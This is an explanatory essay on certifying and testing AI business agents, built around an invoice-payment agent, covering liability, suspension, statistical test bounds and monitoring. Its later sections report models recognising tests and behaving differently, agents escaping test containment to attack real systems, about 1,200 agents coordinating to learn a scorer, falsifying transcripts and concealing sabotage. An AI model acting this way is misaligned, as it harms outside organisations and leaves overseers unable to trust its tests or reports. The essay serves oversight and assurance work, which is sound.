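The developer, builder, manager and clerk were not equally able to prevent theft. Suppose 1,000 forged invoices reach the builder's customers in a year and the model follows 40 of them. If the developer halves the model's error rate, 20 thefts remain. If the builder adds the check on accounts, almost none remain, unless a thief also alters the supplier record. A manager's approval could work nearly as well, but only if managers look carefully each time. The clerk could act only after the money had left, when the bank might no longer be able to recover it.

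In this case the builder should carry most of the responsibility. That would change if the builder had supplied the check and the toy maker had switched it off to save time. So it makes little sense to hold one party responsible for everything an agent does. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act is a better model, since it makes one company responsible for how a vehicle drives and another for its condition on the road.

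That division works because both companies need official permission, which puts their names on record before anyone rides in the vehicle. A business needs no such permission to start using an invoice agent, so the parties would have to settle responsibility by contract. The contract would name the company responsible for each safeguard and require the developer to give notice before changing the model. Without one, the toy maker will probably bear the loss, because its own software instructed the bank to pay. The toy maker could negotiate these terms with a small software vendor, but probably not with a large model developer.

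### Incident reporting and independent investigation

Aircraft investigators often have to reconstruct events from wreckage, whereas someone investigating the stolen $4,800 could in principle read everything the model received and generated. But the evidence is split among the developer, the builder, the toy maker and its bank, and any of them may delete its part within weeks. Somebody would need the power to make all four preserve and hand over their records. Even complete records might not explain why the model followed this invoice and ignored a similar one.

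The reporting threshold also has to change. A plane crash is obvious, but a single wrong payment can look like an ordinary accounting error. California requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but one stolen payment is far too small to qualify. If 500 companies lose $4,800 each to the same weakness, the total is $2.4 million, and the companies may not know about each other's losses. The builder could report such losses in batches, along with near misses, which would be easy to count because the software can record each time the payment tool rejects an unknown account.

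Brundage and colleagues warn that bad publicity after incident reports could lead developers to hide problems and assessors to soften their findings. They also note that assessors depend on the developer's goodwill for access to its next model. An investigator modelled on the NTSB, with its own right to evidence, couldn't examine every theft, but it could investigate the worst ones and publish their causes so that other builders could fix the same weaknesses.

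### Power to suspend

Of all the features, the power to stop operation depends most on something that most business agents lack, which is a need for permission to operate. The FAA can ground an aircraft and California can take Waymo off its freeways because aircraft and Waymo need that permission. If AIUC withdrew its certificate from the invoice agent, the toy maker could keep using the agent.

Companies that control access to other systems could do part of the enforcement against AI agents. A card network can cancel the token that lets a shopping agent pay, and a bank can refuse payments from a particular program. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) suggest tying this power to certification. In their model, a user wants an agent to operate her account on a platform, such as an online shop. Developers invest too little if the platform may refuse any agent, because it could shut them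 out later. If the platform must accept every agent, developers invest too little in safety because others bear part of the harm.

In the third arrangement, a platform can refuse any uncertified agent, but it can't refuse a certified one merely because it is automated. Suspending an agent's certificate would remove this protected access, which would give suspension real force. The arrangement comes from a theoretical model with illustrative simulations, not evidence from a working scheme. It also depends on a meaningful certificate, because a poor one would force platforms to admit agents they had good reason to keep out.

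A suspension needn't stop the whole agent. A bank could block the invoice agent's payments while the agent kept matching invoices to orders, just as California left Waymo's city service running. Suspending a widely used model would be far more disruptive, because thousands of companies might depend on it for unrelated work. If anyone can download the model, its developer can't switch off copies that have already been downloaded. Even a narrow suspension requires somebody to take over the work. If the toy maker has cut its accounts team from six people to one, its suppliers may have to wait for their money.

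## Why a certificate for an agent covers so little

Even if an independent party had appointed the invoice agent's assessor, and a bank would block the agent's payments if it lost its certificate, the certificate would still give the toy maker less assurance than a laboratory report on its paint. The agent may have changed since the tests, the tests may have covered only a small part of what it can do, and even a perfect score does not rule out rare but expensive failures.

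### What changes after the test

An assessor tests one combination of parts. Several parties can then change a part without asking the others.

| Part | A change that could matter | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new version replaces the old one | The model developer |
| Instructions | Finance staff add "pay urgent invoices the same day" | The toy maker, and the vendor if the product has built-in instructions |
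| Tools and connecting program | An update lets the payment tool accept foreign accounts | The software vendor |
| Permissions | The payment limit rises from $5,000 to $20,000 | The toy maker |
| Connected data | Someone edits a supplier's record, or the agent saves a wrong note | Suppliers, the toy maker's staff and the agent itself |

*Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks?* (2026), published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, summarises a paper in which four British regulators describe a similar split. Model providers might build the basic tools for monitoring and emergency shutdown, system providers would adapt them, and deployers would oversee the agent in use. The regulators still hold the deployer legally responsible for compliance, so the toy maker may have to answer for a change it didn't know about.

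A rough calculation shows how fast a certificate could go out of date. Suppose, purely for illustration, that four material changes arrive each month at random times. The chance that none has arrived after t days is

e^(−4t/30)

which falls to one half when t = 30 × ln 2 ÷ 4 ≈ 5.2. The median time to the first change is therefore about five days. If the assessor needed ten days to repeat its tests, another change would arrive before it finished 74% of the time. Kate Jones, who runs the regulators' joint forum, said that "agents operate at machine pace while assurance runs at human speed", as ICAEW reports.

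Real changes are less random than this. A vendor could release them together once a month, which would make each certificate last longer but delay repairs. Some developers also let customers stay on a fixed model version for a while. Nobody can delay changes to the connected data, though, because new invoices arrive every day.

There is little public evidence on how often a model update makes an agent less reliable. For now, a vendor has to run the same tests on both versions to find out whether a particular update has done so.

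### Certificates that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose a live certification. If a condition listed on the certificate changed, such as the model version, an assessor would flag or downgrade the certificate until somebody had reviewed the change. Assessors would examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would monitor the settings and behaviour continuously.

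England's change control rules for tall buildings suggest how to grade the changes. The vendor could simply log a new supplier, rerun its automated tests after rewording the instructions, and seek fresh approval before replacing the model. Deciding which grade a change belongs in is the hard part. Brundage and colleagues find no consensus on what should trigger recertification, and warn that an agent's behaviour may change subtly or gradually. A sentence added to the instructions could matter more than a large software update. Changes to the payment tool or its limits should probably always need approval, because they determine how much money the agent can move by mistake.

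A certificate that lapses too easily could also discourage repairs. If a vendor loses its certificate whenever it fixes a security hole, it has a reason to leave the hole open until the next assessment. One solution would be to let the repaired agent keep working during the review, with a lower payment limit.

Another approach is to assess how the vendor handles changes. Deloitte's *The Role of Assurance in an Agentic Ecosystem* argues that outside assessors should increasingly examine how an organisation governs its agents, because testing tens of thousands of them by traditional methods would take too many people. Deloitte sells this kind of assurance, but the argument is partly persuasive. An assessor could trace a few recent updates through the vendor's checks, much as an auditor might at a maker of self-driving cars. The assessor's findings could still hold after the next update if the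 vendor kept to the same process.

A dangerous version can still pass a sound process, as MCAS did when Boeing and the FAA followed the certification process for the 737 MAX. The toy maker therefore needs both an assessment of the vendor's process and test results for the version it uses. Automating the tests would make them affordable to repeat after every release.

### Tasks without a boundary

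A refund agent for an online shop has a small job. Suppose there are five reasons for a refund, four order stages, five price bands and three payment methods. That makes 300 combinations, and testing each one ten times takes 3,000 tests.

A general computer-using agent operates a screen, mouse and keyboard to do whatever its user asks, from booking a flight to editing a contract. If it has 20 possible actions at each of ten steps, there are

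20^10 ≈ 10 trillion

possible sequences. At a thousand tests a second, trying them all would take more than 300 years.

Both figures are illustrative, and neither is a fair measure of the work, because most of the 10 trillion sequences are pointless or harmless, while customers can word each of the 300 refund cases in countless ways. More importantly, the shop can say which requests are in scope and have the agent refuse the rest. The general agent has no operating domain like the one that keeps a driverless taxi off the motorway, so a tester doesn't know what to sample from.

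*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, draws a similar contrast between a curtain airbag and an automated driver. Engineers can test the airbag in a laboratory because they can define and recreate the conditions in which it has to work. An automated driver faces such varied conditions that it also needs extensive testing on public roads.

Testers can estimate how much they have missed. The Good-Turing method, which biologists use to estimate undiscovered species, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If testers find 30 kinds of failure in 2,000 test tasks, 12 of which occurred only once, the chance that the next task reveals a new kind is about 12 in 2,000, or 0.6%.

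*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a rule for when to stop testing. A developer who checks an ordinary upper bound after every test, and stops as soon as it looks low enough, may stop because of a lucky run of results. The paper's bound remains valid however often the developer checks it. On records of real coding agents, it was also tighter than the Good-Turing bounds tested.

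The basic method assumes that each test is a random draw from the tasks the agent will meet in use, and that the mix of tasks stays the same. An extension lets testers sample differently if they know how their sample differs from real use. Last month's requests are a reasonable guide to future requests for a refund agent, but a poor one for a general agent whose users keep finding new things to ask for. Li and colleagues also explain that nobody can say in advance how many tests are enough without making assumptions about use, because failures could come in so many rare kinds that nearly every task would still bring a new one.

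Narrow permissions are the best answer to this problem. Tuan and Sanyal give the example of an agent that looks for money laundering. It may flag a transaction, file two kinds of official report and escalate a case, but it can't approve a loan or make a trade. A tester can concentrate on those few actions and include cases just above and below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Tuan and Sanyal would also require more tests and a higher pass mark for agents that act with less human approval.

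Restrictions this tight make an agent less useful, since one that can take only four actions is no longer a general agent. A company could compromise by letting the agent read widely but routing every payment through a single tool with strict limits. An assessor could then certify those limits without predicting everything the agent might be asked to do.

### The rule of three

Even when testers know what to sample, rare failures take a great many tests to rule out. Suppose an agent fails on a share p of its tasks. If n tests are independent, the chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

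(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, 3,000 clean tests give an upper bound of 0.1%, or 1,000 failures per million tasks. The agent's true failure rate may be much lower, but an agent with a rate of 0.1% would still have about a 5% chance of passing every test.

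Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to one per million would take 3 million tests without a failure. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 1,600 per million.

An assessor could include the bound in the certificate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, reports one for its own results. It found no false admissions among 20 components, but reported that the true rate could be as high as 13.9%, which is below the 20% tolerance it had set beforehand.

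Small test sets can hide large differences between agents. An agent that fails on 1% of tasks has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row, and one that fails on 0.1% has a 90% chance. If both pass and each then handles 20,000 invoices a month, the first will make about 200 errors a month and the second about 20. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that language models with similar benchmark scores can differ roughly tenfold in expected failures in use. The count also depends on what a tester calls a failure. The paper's strictest definition covers only harmful output, and its broadest also includes gibberish.

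### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough for a similar claim about injuries.

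RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that it might be impossible to gauge the safety of driverless cars accurately until a great many are on the roads. Agents are easier to test widely before release, because a vendor can run thousands of copies overnight in a simulated office.

But the calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher who agrees with RAND's conclusion, points out in a quotation in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Replacing an agent's model would largely restart the count of tests. In the earlier example of four material changes a month, a vendor claiming one failure per million tasks would have to run 3 million tests in the week or so between changes. Some results might carry over after a small change, just as the toy car's wood and wheels need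 no new test when only the paint is different.

Clean tests are much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two models, one of which produces harmful output half as often as the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the safer model is about 14 times as likely to get through 520 prompts without harm. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so a clean result barely helps to tell the models apart. A certificate based on a few hundred tests could therefore be useful evidence about everyday errors while giving almost none about rare disasters.

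### Attackers and near-identical tests

The rule of three also assumes that tests are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Thieves undermine both assumptions. Suppose one in 10,000 forged invoice designs fools the agent. A tester who tries designs at random will probably miss it, but a thief can adjust his design after each failure. Once he finds one that works, he can send it to every company that uses the agent. Losses therefore depend more on how hard the weakness is to find than on how rare it is among random invoices.

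Testers can search for weaknesses in the same way, as AIUC does with its adversarial scenarios. Kaur, who works for a security testing company, shows that a well-chosen attack can provide far more evidence than an ordinary prompt. In her illustration, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt is then as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts handled without harm, for a harm that occurs in 0.1% of cases. But an attack that breaks 90% of both safe and unsafe models doesn't help tell them apart. Assessors should therefore try their attacks on agents of known quality and publish the results. Even a good attack can't measure how many failures occur per million ordinary invoices, because it isn't a random sample of them.

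Automated test generators create a less obvious problem. Suppose the 3,000 tests consist of 30 basic invoices, each in 100 slightly different versions. If the agent resists one version, it will probably resist the others. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of tests as

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of versions of each invoice and r measures how closely their results agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for perfect agreement. With an illustrative r of 0.2, the 3,000 tests are worth about 144, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 2%. If every test is clean, the results can't reveal r, since there are no failures to compare. The assessor should at least report how many basic designs it used.

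### When every copy fails together

Suppose 1,000 companies run copies of the same invoice agent, and all of them receive a new kind of forged invoice for $4,800. If each copy has an independent 0.1% chance of paying, an average of one company will pay, and almost certainly no more than five will. If all the copies respond the same way, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody pays and a 0.1% chance that everybody does, for a total loss of $4.8 million. The average loss is the same in both cases, so an average failure rate on a certificate wouldn't distinguish them. Real agents probably fall in between, because their instructions and permissions differ and a model's output can vary from run to run.

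Adding more safety checks helps less if the checks share a model. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives illustrative figures for a care robot whose three layers of protection fail 5%, 10% and 8% of the time. If the layers failed independently, all three would fail together 0.04% of the time. The paper instead uses 0.4%, ten times as high. One of the robot's layers relies on a separate model of physical movement, so a fault in the language model needn't affect it. In the invoice agent, a payment tool that rejects unknown accounts provides a similar separate check.

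Spending limits reduce losses even from errors that the tests missed. If 3,000 independent and representative tests cannot rule out one wrong payment in 1,000, a $5,000 limit allows an average loss of up to $5 per invoice. A $500 limit reduces that to 50 cents without any more testing. A bank could also limit the total that all copies of the agent may send to any one new account, which would stop the losses from a shared failure before they reached $4.8 million.

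### Monitoring and automated assessors

Monitoring provides evidence that testing before release can't, because it covers real tasks and the agent's current version. Deloitte suggests recording prompts, tool requests, policy decisions and human interventions while agents work. At 200 invoices a day, a model update that raised the invoice agent's error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100 would increase errors from one every five days to two a day. A vendor that counted errors could notice the change within a week.

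An error count includes only the errors that somebody discovers. If a toy maker's agent accepts a thief's bank details as a supplier's, the real supplier may take three weeks to complain, and by then the thief has the money. The toy maker could hold the first payment to any new account for two days, which would give staff time to act on a warning. An outside assessor would also need to check that the records are complete, since the vendor may control what the software logs.

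The volume of testing creates a demand for automated assessors. If a person took five minutes to judge each result, 3 million tests would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. Li and colleagues extend their method to use an automated judge, such as another language model, for part of the work. The method still needs some reliable labels because such a judge makes mistakes.

If the judge misses some of the agent's failures, the tests support only a weaker bound on the failure rate. When a judge that detects a share d of failures reports none in n tests, the upper bound is roughly 3/(n × d). For 3,000 tests, a perfect judge would give a bound of 1,000 failures per million, one that catches 90% of failures would give about 1,100, and one that catches half would give 2,000. These illustrative figures assume that somebody has measured d for the failures that matter. A judge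 built on the same model as the agent may be fooled by the same line in a forged invoice, and d could then be close to zero for that attack. Assessors can reduce this risk by using a different model for the judge and by mixing in known failures to see how many it finds.

Accounting and audit firms are already adopting AI agents for their own work. In June, Fieldguide (2026) announced that Cherry Bekaert, one of the 20 largest American accounting firms, would use its software, which includes AI agents, for financial audits, internal audits and SOC work. Fieldguide holds an AIUC-1 certificate, so one certified agent could soon help gather the evidence for another's certificate. In July, Cherry Hill Advisory (2026) launched an internal audit service with 19 agents, led by human practitioners. *Cherry Hill Advisory touts AI agent-led EQAs* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that by September the firm was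 also offering outside reviews of companies' internal audit departments by a team made up mainly of agents.

Neither company's announcement gives an error rate for its agents. Before relying on an automated assessor, a buyer should ask how many planted faults it missed and whether it runs on the same model as the agent it checks.

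## Why testing agents differs from testing buildings, vehicles and accounts

Calculations of how many tests are needed assume that an agent behaves in a test as it does at work. A building inspector can safely assume this of a steel beam, which carries its load the same way whether or not anyone is watching. A language model's output depends on the text it receives, and the text of a test often differs from that of real work. If a model can tell the two apart, an agent that rejects every forged invoice in a test might still pay one when working for the toy maker.

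### Test recognition

Test recognition, which developers usually call evaluation awareness, means that a model's output or internal activity distinguishes a test from real use. The term does not imply consciousness. The ability can develop without anyone programming it, because models train on text describing many AI tests and then on large numbers of graded exercises, and because test scenarios tend to be tidier and more dramatic than office work.

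In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen piece of real use 83% of the time. The figure was 92% for people, and would be 50% for guessing.

Needham and colleagues asked the question directly, so their experiment doesn't show how often recognition occurs unprompted. Developers look for unprompted recognition in two ways. The simpler is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI has another model search this reasoning for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how the work will be graded, rewarded or monitored, as quoted in *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. Forkast reported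 a higher rate of metagaming for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a safety report published with the model, also records significantly more recognition of testing in the model's written reasoning than in that of earlier models.

The other way is to examine the model's internal activity while it works. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's card. Within those conversations, the model wrote about a possible test in 1.1% of turns, and its internal activity clearly pointed to recognition in 6.8%, but both occurred in only 0.3%. Another 9.4% of turns were unclear. Each method therefore missed most of what the other found, and the true rate could be well above either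 figure.

Even the direction of change in how often models recognize tests can be uncertain. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's card, reports that written recognition of being tested had risen since the previous models by one measure and fallen by another. Anthropic trusted the measure that showed a rise.

### What a clean result is worth

A model's recognition that it is being tested spoils the test only if it changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic checked this in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity associated with test recognition and rerunning its behavioural tests. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then went along with misuse and harmful instructions modestly more often, while other results barely changed. The ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look slightly safer than it was. But Anthropic also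 suggested that suspecting a test might be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would help in real use too. The intervention had little effect on recognition that the model didn't put into writing, so the experiment may understate the difference.

The worst case is easy to calculate. Suppose the invoice agent passes 3,000 independent tests, but whenever it recognises a test it rejects forgeries that it would pay at work. Only the unrecognised tests then count as evidence. If q is the share it recognises, the upper bound on its failure rate becomes

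3 ÷ (3,000 × (1 − q))

If q is 29%, the bound rises from 1,000 failures per million to about 1,400, a tolerable increase. At 90% it is 10,000, and at 100% the tests set no bound. Anthropic's 29% comes from its own behavioural tests and may not apply to invoices. Recognition may also be most common in the tests that matter most, because a dramatic forgery looks more like a test than a routine bill does.

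A perfect score is therefore hard to interpret. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be much better behaved, or the test may have resembled something in its training. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

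### Volkswagen, error and fraud

Cars have behaved differently under test too. For several years until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official laboratory test and ran the full emission controls only during it. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust on the road and found up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they were not evidence of what the cars emitted in ordinary driving.

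Engineers wrote that deception into Volkswagen's software, where investigators could find it, and the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017. A language model can behave differently in tests without anyone having programmed it to, and its developer may be as surprised as the customer. The highest level that Brundage and colleagues propose would require an auditor to rule out deception by the company, but an honest company could still pass on misleading test results.

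Auditors distinguish unintentional error from deliberate fraud, and they are more likely to miss fraud because someone is hiding it. An accidental mistake is as likely to be in the auditor's sample as anywhere else, but a forger can prepare good paperwork for the invoices the auditor will probably choose. An AI agent that recognises when it is being tested can skew the evidence in the same way, by failing least often where the assessor looks, even if nobody intended this.

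An assessor can borrow the auditor's defences without settling the question of intent. Auditing standards call for some unpredictable procedures and for evidence from outside the company. For an agent, that could mean using test cases the developer has never seen, some copied from real work, and comparing test results with records of the agent in use. The European Union responded similarly to the Volkswagen scandal by adding emissions tests on public roads.

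### Tests that reached real systems

Testing an agent's hacking skills can hurt people outside the laboratory, whereas measuring the lead in a toy's paint can't. OpenAI's technical report, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) all describe agents that acted against real organisations during such tests.

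| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents reached | 41 production server processes and four private code repositories at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Systems of three organisations, including several hundred rows of one's production data | A public open-source project and the people who maintain it |
| Why containment failed | A shared software service inside the test environment gave an indirect route to the internet | A misunderstanding with a testing partner left internet access on | AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had no monitoring built for the test |
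| How the tester found out | An alert on 19 July, then a comparison with Hugging Face's findings | A review of 141,006 test runs | Its security team noticed unusual data transfers |

In May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but the next day agents got out through another weakness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that the company had failed to act on several warning signs.

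The test itself contributed to this behaviour. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as any other. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible unless the agent went beyond its scope, though AISI also saw agents do this when the instructions were sound.

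In Anthropic's incidents, models treated real systems as a test, the reverse of the usual problem, in which a model recognises that it is being tested. According to the prompt, they were in a simulation without internet access. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but concluded that the environment was simulated, partly because the date, 2026, looked staged. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack even after identifying the target as real in its reasoning, while a newer internal model stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

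Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs were involved. If the company had reviewed 3,000 runs at random, it would have had about a 12% chance of seeing any of the six. The rate was far higher at AISI, where 10 of 122 runs included unsanctioned actions, nine of them among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. But AISI's runs weren't independent, since some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left online.

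### Accrediting a laboratory that has to contain its tests

Besides being competent and impartial, a laboratory that tests hacking agents has to protect outsiders, as one that handles dangerous viruses does. The 2026 incidents suggest several things an accreditation body should check:

- Someone who didn't build the test environment looks for routes out of it before each series of tests, including routes through shared services.
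- The laboratory confirms that the intended solution works.
- Staff or software monitor the run as it happens, and somebody has both the authority and the duty to stop it.
- The contract between developer and laboratory says who is responsible for internet access.
- The laboratory reports any escape to the accreditation body and to the people affected.

The accreditation body could also stage a harmless escape and time the response. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovery, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. OpenAI's agents were on the internet for 11 days before the alert that led to the shutdown. Both organisations employ experts, so an accreditation body shouldn't waive this exercise because a laboratory has expert staff or is publicly run.

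### What 1,200 agents did together

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through the shared software service, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

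The agents divided the work. One posted login details it had found online and later discovered a weakness in Hugging Face's systems. Another reproduced the attack and shared it, and hundreds more then used it. For a time, a single agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it. At least one agent refused after describing the activity as malicious in its reasoning, according to a comment quoted in LessWrong's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

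The test scored each agent separately, so it couldn't have measured any of this. Suppose an agent working alone has a 0.1% chance of finding a way into some system. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 0.70

or 70%. If the agents can share the discovery, all 1,200 may then get in. METR is less sure how much the cooperation achieved overall, because some of it was a distraction and the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer by 13 July.

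OpenAI thinks the behaviour came from training in which models worked together through an official tool. Business agents may interact without any such training. Suppose a supplier's agent resends an unpaid invoice every hour with a new reference number, and the toy maker's agent pays each one as a new bill. Both agents could have passed every test that didn't include the other. Shea Brown of BABL AI told fathomai that an outside auditor may have to test an agent's components one at a time and then judge whether the whole system is probably safe. That judgement is even harder when the parts belong to different companies. A cladding fire test covers only the wall tested, and a certificate for an agent could similarly name the other agents that the assessor included in the test.

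### Records for an investigator

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without learning which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had its own records but did not at first connect them with the attack. The two companies found the link when they compared stolen login details and some matched. The useful evidence came from a separate source, as it does when an auditor asks the bank directly.

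An investigator needs a good deal from the tester:

- the instructions, the permissions and everything the model received and generated;
- the time and actual effect of each action, recorded where the agent can't alter it;
- network traffic and messages between agents;
- the alerts that staff saw and what they decided;
- a preserved copy of the model, with its training records.

METR's three investigators had much of the first and third items. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. But the transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, and the investigators couldn't run the internal model behind most of the attack. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis because of the volume of material, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack.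 GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often accepted the agents' own account of events.

METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently to mislead the automatic scorer. The cases it found were obvious, small experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if METR's transcripts came from a different log, but METR's scope didn't include confirming OpenAI's report, so this remains unsettled.

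OpenAI also set the scope of METR's work and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment apart from computing credits, but it admits that some drafting decisions were influenced by concern about discouraging future invitations. A LessWrong reader called for the access and editorial independence that American accident investigators have. METR has said that a full inquiry should trace misbehaviour back to training, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

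### How far to trust written reasoning

Aircraft investigators have cockpit recordings, but no record of what a pilot was thinking. A model's written reasoning looks like such a record. In these cases, it showed why agents joined the attack and where Mythos 5 went wrong about the simulation. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes that model's written reasoning as a good reflection of its later behaviour.

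The reasoning can also leave things out. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 recognizes tests to a significant degree and does not always put this in writing. OpenAI found that late in one training run, some reasoning became so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model was treating a scenario as a test. Summaries written for users are even less reliable. Forkast reports that in 76% of the cases where GPT-5.6 Sol continued an act of sabotage, its reasoning discussed the sabotage but the model did not disclose it.

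An investigator should therefore give more weight to admissions in the agent's reasoning than to their absence. A note that an action is out of scope is strong evidence that the agent did not misread its instructions. The absence of such a note proves little, and the investigator still has to check what the agent did against outside records.

### Monitoring, model internals and contained laboratories

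Monitoring a model in real use avoids the problem of the model recognising a test. OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the rollouts it checked. In preliminary experiments, its production instructions and software also cut the rate at which a model attacked out-of-scope systems by a factor of more than 100. These are the company's own figures, and it tested the safeguards on an attack it already understood. The safeguards were switched off where the attack happened, so monitoring has to cover use in laboratories as well as by customers.

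Examining a model's internals can reveal that it recognizes a test even when its written reasoning doesn't mention this. Outside assessors would also need access to those internals and the ability to repeat experiments like Anthropic's on Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview figures show that the method still misses a lot. An assessor who finds internal signs of recognition could reasonably place less confidence in a clean result, but shouldn't treat their absence as proof that the model behaved normally.

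Contained laboratories protect outsiders but make tests less realistic. A test without internet access can't show how an agent would behave with it, and the agent may more easily recognise an artificial network as a test. AISI allowed internet access partly for this reason. It now plans finer controls on what agents can reach, which might preserve some of the realism. For the most dangerous skills, laboratories should accept a less realistic test in a sealed environment. For an invoice agent, an assessor can get more realistic evidence by watching it handle real bills while a person approves every payment.
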